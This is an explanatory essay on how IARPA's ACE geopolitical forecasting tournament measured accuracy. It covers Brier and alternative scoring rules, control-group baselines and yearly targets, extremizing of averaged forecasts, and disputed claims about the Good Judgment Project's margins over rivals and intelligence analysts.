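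The plain Brier score was a problem for questions whose answers were ranges, because it ignores how close a wrong answer was. Suppose a question offers three ranges for the price of oil, from low to high, and the price ends in the highest. One team gives the ranges probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Both score 1.14, though the first team put most of its probability on the range next to the correct one.

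The ordered version of the rule turns the three ranges into two yes-or-no questions, whether the price will be above the lowest range and whether it will be in the highest. The first team gave these probabilities of 90 and 20 percent, which score 0.02 and 1.28, for an average of 0.65. The second gave them 30 and 20 percent, which score 0.98 and 1.28, for an average of 1.13. Forecasters still get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, because each part is an ordinary Brier score.

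ACE had apparently adopted this rule by its second year. The evidence is a comment in swiftsam's *ordinal brier scoring* (2014), a short program probably written by Samuel Swift of the Good Judgment Project. The comment cites an appendix to a document named "ACE_TE_Plan_OY1_v3". "TE" presumably means test and evaluation, and "OY1" the first option year, which was ACE's second year. It is unclear whether IARPA also used the rule in the first year.

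The change affected questions with ordered answers, which Merkle and Hartman found made up 21 percent of a sample of 76 from ACE. The formula they print counts only one side of each yes-or-no split, so it gives half the values above. The 2014 program counts both sides if it uses the two-sided rule.

### Calibration and discrimination

Two forecasters can earn the same Brier score in different ways, so researchers often split it into parts:

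Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + variability

A hypothetical forecaster answers 100 yes-or-no questions, giving 50 of the events an 80 percent chance and the other 50 a 20 percent chance. Of the events given an 80 percent chance, 35 happen, and 5 of the others do.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probabilities the forecaster gave and how often the events happened. Events the forecaster put at 80 percent happened 70 percent of the time, and those put at 20 percent happened 10 percent of the time. Both gaps are 0.1, so the calibration error is 0.01, or 0.02 on the 0-to-2 scale.

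Discrimination, which the scoring literature calls "resolution", measures how far each group's frequency was from the overall frequency. Here 40 percent of all the events happened, so both groups were 30 points away. That gives 0.18 on the same scale, and a higher figure is better. Variability depends only on the overall frequency and is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. The total is therefore 0.02 − 0.18 + 0.48 = 0.32.

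If 40 percent of the events in a set of questions happened, a forecaster who said 40 percent every time would have perfect calibration but no discrimination, and would score 0.48. Such forecasts match the overall frequency of events but don't help anyone predict which governments will fall.

Applying the split to ACE takes some care, because its questions had different numbers of answers and no common meaning for "yes". Merkle and Hartman shuffled the order of the answers many times and averaged the results. The values depend partly on this procedure, so they are best for comparing systems on the same questions. For four forecasting systems in the tournament, they found:

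| System | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.353 | 0.198 | 0.607 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.149 | 0.597 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.138 | 0.573 |
| 4 | 0.349 | 0.136 | 0.553 |

Systems 1 and 4 had almost the same overall score, but System 1 was the best at separating events that would happen from those that would not and the worst calibrated, while System 4 was the reverse. Knowing this helps a sponsor because calibration is often easier to fix. If a system's 90 percent forecasts regularly come true 80 percent of the time, an analyst can lower them, but that adjustment can't add missing knowledge about which events are more likely.

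Training and teamwork improved both calibration and discrimination among the Good Judgment Project's volunteers, and the superforecasters stood out especially for discrimination. Calibration was worst when people claimed certainty. Forecasts of 100 percent made in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent for those made in the last fifth.

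A good method can still score badly on a single question. On the question about a lethal clash in the China Seas, the project's trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone. Constant forecasts of about 15 percent and 19 percent would have produced those scores. The clash became lethal when a fishing captain killed an officer. If that had not happened, the lower forecast would have scored better. The difference on this question changed the average across the first year's 85 questions by less than 0.002.

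### Other ways to measure accuracy

The logarithmic rule is the main alternative to the Brier score. It takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, and lower scores are again better. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 10 percent chance, the logarithmic score is 2.3. At 1 percent it is 4.6, and at 0 it is infinite. The corresponding Brier scores are 1.62, 1.96 and 2. This is a serious weakness of the Brier score for a sponsor worried about rare disasters, because a forecaster who ruled the event out scores barely worse than one who gave it a 1 percent chance.

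Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, points to another advantage of the logarithmic rule. With more than two answers, it is the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to the correct one. Under the Brier rule, a forecaster who puts 60 percent on the correct answer scores 0.24 if the other 40 percent is split equally between two wrong answers, and 0.32 if it all goes to one of them. It's hard to see why the second forecast should score worse when the answers have no natural order.

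The drawback of logarithmic scoring is that one confident mistake can ruin a forecaster's whole record. On Metaculus, which uses a logarithmic rule, scores on yes-or-no questions range from +99.9 to −897. The Brier score cannot exceed 2, so a single question can move an average over 100 questions by at most 0.02. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this limited effect with a prediction market, where one large bet can account for much of a trader's gains or losses.

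The spherical rule divides the probability given to the correct answer by the square root of the sum of all the squared probabilities. It is also proper, and it penalizes extreme overconfidence less than the Brier rule does. Mellers and colleagues repeated their analysis with both alternatives, and their main results on training and teamwork held under all three rules. The findings are therefore unlikely to depend on how severely the Brier score penalizes confident mistakes. They could still be affected by problems unrelated to the scoring formula, such as volunteers choosing their own questions.

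Proper rules can also differ in how much effort they encourage. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) models an expert who must estimate how often a biased coin lands heads and can pay for practice flips. Every proper rule gives the expert a reason to report honestly, but some give more reason than others to keep flipping. This difference matters less in ACE, where volunteers could not earn money for accuracy.

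Another option is the area under the curve, which measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting as half. For the forecaster with 100 questions, it is about 0.81. If the forecaster had said 60 and 40 percent instead of 80 and 20, the area would be the same, but the Brier score would worsen from 0.32 to 0.40. The area is a useful supplement, but IARPA wanted probabilities that officials could use as stated.

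Item response models come from educational testing and estimate people's skill and the difficulty of the questions together. Schuler and colleagues prefer them for measuring individual skill, and they suit volunteers who answered different questions at different times. IARPA needed them less because it was comparing teams that all had to answer the same questions every day. With a contract at stake, it was also easier to tell a team that its average Brier score was too high than to defend a statistical model's assumptions.

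## The control crowd and the yearly accuracy targets

A Brier score of 0.25 might be excellent in a year of hard questions but poor in a year of easy ones, so IARPA compared each team with a control group that answered the same questions. In the solicitation, IARPA planned for the government's evaluators to recruit this group separately from the teams' volunteers and to use the unweighted average of its forecasts as the baseline. David Brooks wrote in a 2013 *New York Times* column, reprinted in Tetlock's *A Short Course in Superforecasting* (2015), that IARPA hired a consulting firm to run the group.

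A plain average suited IARPA because it was hard to beat and simple, with no settings that a team could accuse the evaluators of getting wrong. IARPA set its numerical targets only against this average, not against prediction markets. Tetlock (2015) concedes in *Edge Master Class 2015* that the tournament never showed that its best forecasters could reliably beat markets with plenty of money and traders.

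IARPA compared every team with the same separate control group. If it had compared each team with the average of its own volunteers, a team could have recruited careless people, filtered them out and reported a large gain. A weak control group could still make the targets easier to reach, but only for all teams at once, so their ranking would stay the same.

### Percentage improvement

IARPA measured success as the percentage by which a team's score was lower than the control group's:

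Improvement = 100 × (control score − team score) / control score

If the control group scores 0.40 and a team scores 0.20, the improvement is 50 percent. On yes-or-no questions, the choice of Brier scale doesn't change this percentage, since the one-sided scores would be 0.20 and 0.10.

The result depends as much on the control group as on the team. If a less diligent control group had scored 0.50, the same team would have shown a 60 percent improvement without forecasting any better. IARPA's milestones set no minimum size or level of activity for the control group.

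Some of the error is also unavoidable. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous 2019) splits a forecaster's expected score into one part due to the unpredictability of the events, which is the same for everyone, and another due to the forecaster's own errors. In one example, there are 100 questions with true probabilities spread evenly from 5 to 95 percent. Someone who knew every one of those probabilities would still average 0.335 on the 0-to-2 scale, only 16 percent better than a control group that scored 0.40.

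That would have missed even IARPA's first target. ACE's questions must have been more predictable, at least near their deadlines, or no team could have achieved the gains reported later. But IARPA could hardly have known this in 2010, before anyone had answered the questions.

### The targets

IARPA published two sets of targets within six weeks of each other:

| Year | May 2010 briefing | June 2010 solicitation |
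|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 35% | 35% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 65% | 50+% |
| 5 | 65+% | no fifth year |

The final-year target in each plan was the previous year's figure with a plus sign. IARPA intended to try the methods on intelligence analysts that year, so it was mainly asking teams to keep their gains with a different group of forecasters.

IARPA did not explain why it dropped the 65 percent target. Shortening the program from five years to four removed one step from the schedule, and that may be the whole reason. Matheny had also invited feedback at the May briefing, which he called bidders' "chance to alter the course of events", so some may have argued that 65 percent was unrealistic. The new plan was harder in one respect, because teams no longer chose the questions for their first 20 percent improvement.

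Tetlock remembers easier targets of 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent. His book, as quoted by AI Impacts, also puts the 50 percent target in the fourth year, a year later than in the solicitation. IARPA may have lowered the middle targets after it awarded the contracts, or Tetlock may have misremembered them. He says the Good Judgment Project beat the fourth-year target in its first year and did far better than IARPA or the researchers it consulted had thought possible.

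### How hard the average was to beat

A plain average tends to be too cautious. Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012), in *The Good Judgment Project*, give two reasons. People who know little about a question should stay near 50 percent, which pulls the average toward the middle. The errors are also lopsided. If a well-informed person would put an event at 90 percent, others can be too high by at most 10 points but too low by as many as 90.

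An average of forecasts can be too cautious even when every forecaster has used the available evidence perfectly. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) shows this with a basket that contains a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two people each see it land heads. Each should put the chance that the coin is two-headed at two-thirds, so the average is also two-thirds. That is right if both watched the same flip, but if they watched separate flips, the coin has landed heads twice and the right answer is four-fifths.

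Extremizing the average corrects for this. The government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, gives the example of an average of 70 percent that an algorithm pushes to 90. Suppose that events with an average forecast of 70 percent really happen 90 percent of the time. The expected scores are:

- At 70 percent: 2 × (0.9 × 0.3² + 0.1 × 0.7²) = 0.26.
- At 90 percent: 2 × (0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9²) = 0.18.

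The improvement is 31 percent. With a crowd this cautious, a team could pass the first-year target of 20 percent by adjusting the average forecast, without better forecasters or new information. It would still miss the second-year target of 35 percent.

This makes the baseline look less demanding than its reputation suggested. In its footnotes on promising methods, IARPA's own solicitation cited a 2010 paper by Ranjan and Gneiting, who had shown that averages of well-calibrated forecasts are themselves poorly calibrated. The evaluators could have set a more demanding baseline by using past questions to correct the average for underconfidence.

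Extremizing can also make forecasts less accurate. If everyone in the crowd relied on the same evidence, and events the crowd put at 70 percent happened 70 percent of the time, extremizing to 90 percent would worsen the expected Brier score from 0.42 to 0.50. The right adjustment depends on how much information the forecasters share, which nobody can tell from their probabilities alone. The Good Judgment Project estimated the adjustment from earlier results. Tetlock says extremizing brought ordinary forecasters almost level with the superforecasters in many cases, but did little for the superforecasters, who already shared what they knew.

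A plain average would also respond slowly to news, because it would keep every forecast and most volunteers never revised theirs. Ungar and colleagues gave older forecasts less weight, and in most of their tests the best setting discounted them heavily within days.

In Ungar and colleagues' first-year results, extremizing forecasts improved accuracy most. Discounting old forecasts also helped more than weighting people by tests of intelligence, personality, knowledge and numeracy. This is some evidence against IARPA's bet on detailed data about forecasters.

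One expert interviewed by AI Impacts thought the success of extremizing in the tournament was a fluke. That is hard to reconcile with the 2019 chapter by Mellers and colleagues, who report that their method of combining forecasts beat the alternatives in all four years. But their method also gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, so its success does not show how much extremizing contributed by itself.

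### Where the winning margin came from

Tetlock and colleagues break down the Good Judgment Project's success as follows:

| Source of the gain | Estimated size | Compared with |
|---|---:|---|
| Recruiting and keeping better forecasters | about 10% of the advantage | forecasters in the other programs |
| Training | about 10% | untrained forecasters |
| Teams and prediction markets | about 10% | forecasters working alone |
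| Statistical methods | an additional 35% | unweighted averages |

These figures can't be added to get a 65 percent improvement, because the recruitment figure is a share of the project's lead over its rivals, while the others are gains in accuracy. Each gain also applies only to the error left after the previous one. Reductions of 10, 10 and 35 percent therefore leave 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.65, or 53 percent, of the original error, a total improvement of 47 percent. Counting recruitment as another 10 percent reduction would raise the total improvement to 53 percent.

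By this estimate, better statistics mattered more than training and teamwork combined. A 35 percent improvement would have been just enough to meet the second-year target if the methods had worked as well on the government's control group as on the project's volunteers.

### How large the margin was

The reported margins over the control group range from 60 to 78 percent, partly because the sources appear to use two different control groups:

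| Source | Margin | Period | How the source describes the baseline |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Tetlock's book, quoted by AI Impacts | 60%, then 78% | Years 1 and 2 | the "official control group" |
| Case study | about 70% | after two years | the unweighted average of a benchmark group |
| Tetlock and colleagues | 60% | 2011 to 2013 | untrained people working alone, assigned at random |
| Mellers and colleagues | up to 60% | not stated | the simple mean of "a control condition" |

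The figures in the book and the case study are consistent. If the project beat the official control group by 60 percent on the first year's 85 questions and by 78 percent on the second year's 114, the question-weighted average margin is about 70 percent. Both sources therefore probably compared the project with the crowd that the government's evaluators had recruited.

The published descriptions do not make clear which control group Tetlock and colleagues mean. It sounds like part of the Good Judgment Project's own experiment, in which some volunteers worked alone without training. Their 60 percent would then be a margin over the project's own recruits. The figure from Mellers and colleagues supports this reading, since "as much as 60%" would be an odd way to describe a margin that had reached 78 percent. But Tetlock and colleagues may have misdescribed the official group. Brooks also gives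 60 percent for the first year, apparently against the consulting firm's crowd.

The choice of control group matters because the two crowds were not equally good. Ungar and colleagues chart plain averages for their own control group and for an "Other Control", presumably the government's. They call the latter "less good (or less involved)", so some of the margin over the official baseline may reflect a weak control group. A 60 percent gain over the project's own untrained volunteers would be more impressive, because better recruitment could not explain it.

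Even the book's figures are hard to reconcile. AI Impacts notes that Doug Lorch, the best superforecaster in the second year, scored 0.14 and beat the control group by more than 60 percent. The book also seems to say that Lorch beat the project's algorithm. If the algorithm was 78 percent better than the control group, Lorch's 0.14 implies that the control group scored at least 0.64, which is worse than the 0.53 that AI Impacts gives for assigning equal chances to every answer. Lorch's score and the algorithm's may have covered different questions or used different baselines.

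The margin over the other research teams is also uncertain. Tetlock and colleagues put it at 40 percent. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the company Good Judgment, give a range of 35 to 72 percent, close to the 30 to 70 percent in the book.

A 40 percent margin is hard to reconcile with the case study's claim that the project improved on the benchmark by more than the other four teams combined. If the control group scored 0.40 and the Good Judgment Project scored 0.16, the project's improvement would be 60 percent. A rival whose score the project beat by 40 percent would have scored about 0.27, a 33 percent improvement. Four such rivals would have improved by a total of 133 percent, far more than the project's 60. The claim could still be true if "combined" refers to a pooled forecast from the four teams, or if most of them were much further behind.

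### How much could be luck

A team can also beat or miss its target by chance. Suppose the control group averages 0.40 over 85 questions and a team averages 0.32, the 20 percent improvement that IARPA wanted in the first year. The average gap is 0.08, but the gap will vary from question to question. If its standard deviation is 0.3, the standard error of the average gap is 0.3/√85, or about 0.033. The average gap is then about 2.5 standard errors, which would be unlikely if the team were really no better than the control group.

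The 0.3 is a reasonable assumption. In Aldous's model, it is roughly the spread between two forecasters whose probabilities are typically off by 10 and 15 points. The more accurate of the two gets the better score in about three-quarters of his simulated 100-question tournaments, and in about nine-tenths when the typical errors are 10 and 20 points.

Related questions provide less evidence than independent ones. A team that misjudged Italian politics, for instance, could lose on both Berlusconi questions. If the 85 questions held as much information as 40 independent ones, the gap of 0.08 would be about 1.7 standard errors and much easier to attribute to luck.

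The uncertainty matters most for a team close to its target. A standard error of 0.033 on a control score of 0.40 is about 8 percentage points of improvement, so a team whose true improvement was 20 percent would have about an even chance of missing the target. A team whose true improvement was 28 percent would miss it about one time in six. IARPA had discretion over funding, so it could at least overlook a narrow miss.

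Luck is a poor explanation for the Good Judgment Project's lead. A 60 percent improvement on a control score of 0.40 is a gap of 0.24, or more than seven standard errors on the same assumptions. Even if the 85 questions provided only as much information as 20 independent ones, the gap would be more than three standard errors. The margin may be overstated, however, because Tetlock and colleagues report the results of the project's "best" algorithms. When researchers try many methods and report the winner, some of its advantage is usually luck.

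### The comparison with intelligence analysts

The claim that amateurs beat professional analysts by 25 or 30 percent comes from a different comparison, which used the agencies' classified prediction market as its baseline. Tetlock traces the figure to David Ignatius's *Washington Post* column of November 1, 2013.

The best documented comparison came later, in a study by Seth Goldstein of IARPA and colleagues. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler cite its finding that the Good Judgment Project's best method was 34.7 percent more accurate than the classified market on 139 questions from the program's third year. Fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when Ignatius wrote, so his figure must have come from other data or from a small share of these questions.

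The winning method combined forecasts from ordinary volunteers and superforecasters, gave more weight to people with good records, and extremized the combined forecast. Many people took its win to mean that superforecasters had beaten analysts. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler say that no data exist on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst, and admit that imprecise wording on their company's website added to the confusion.

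Much of the 34.7 percent may have come from the algorithm. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) points out that the project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, so the volunteers had no clear advantage when both crowds used a similar method. The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market.

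The reviewers also object that Goldstein and colleagues picked the winning method after seeing the results. Goldstein and colleagues reply that several other methods came within 2 percent of it, which makes a lucky choice less of a worry. Another problem is that the study used the daily-averaged score, which rewards exaggerating on questions that might close early. The project could tune its algorithms to that score, while traders in both markets had different incentives.

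The market's traders also weren't necessarily experts on the questions they answered. A commenter on the review gives the example of a specialist on the Horn of Africa who bets on the ruble. The classified market had few trades, which makes prices less reliable. A team could therefore beat this market, despite its traders' access to secrets, without being more accurate than the analysts who cover each subject for a living.

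Analysts mainly produce written reports, which are even harder to compare with forecasts. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, took 99 forecasts from 41 reports and posted the same questions on a prediction market. The reports expressed likelihoods in words, so the researchers asked experienced analysts to translate them into probabilities.

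The reports' apparent accuracy depended heavily on who translated them. The translators' average Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, and those who were better forecasters made the reports look more accurate. In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, Mandel (2019) adds that analysts who write reports face far more pressure to account for their judgments than analysts who trade on the market, and that report writers cannot use a fine numerical scale. Even if the market proved more accurate, it would be hard to tell whether the traders knew more or just had more freedom to say what they thought.
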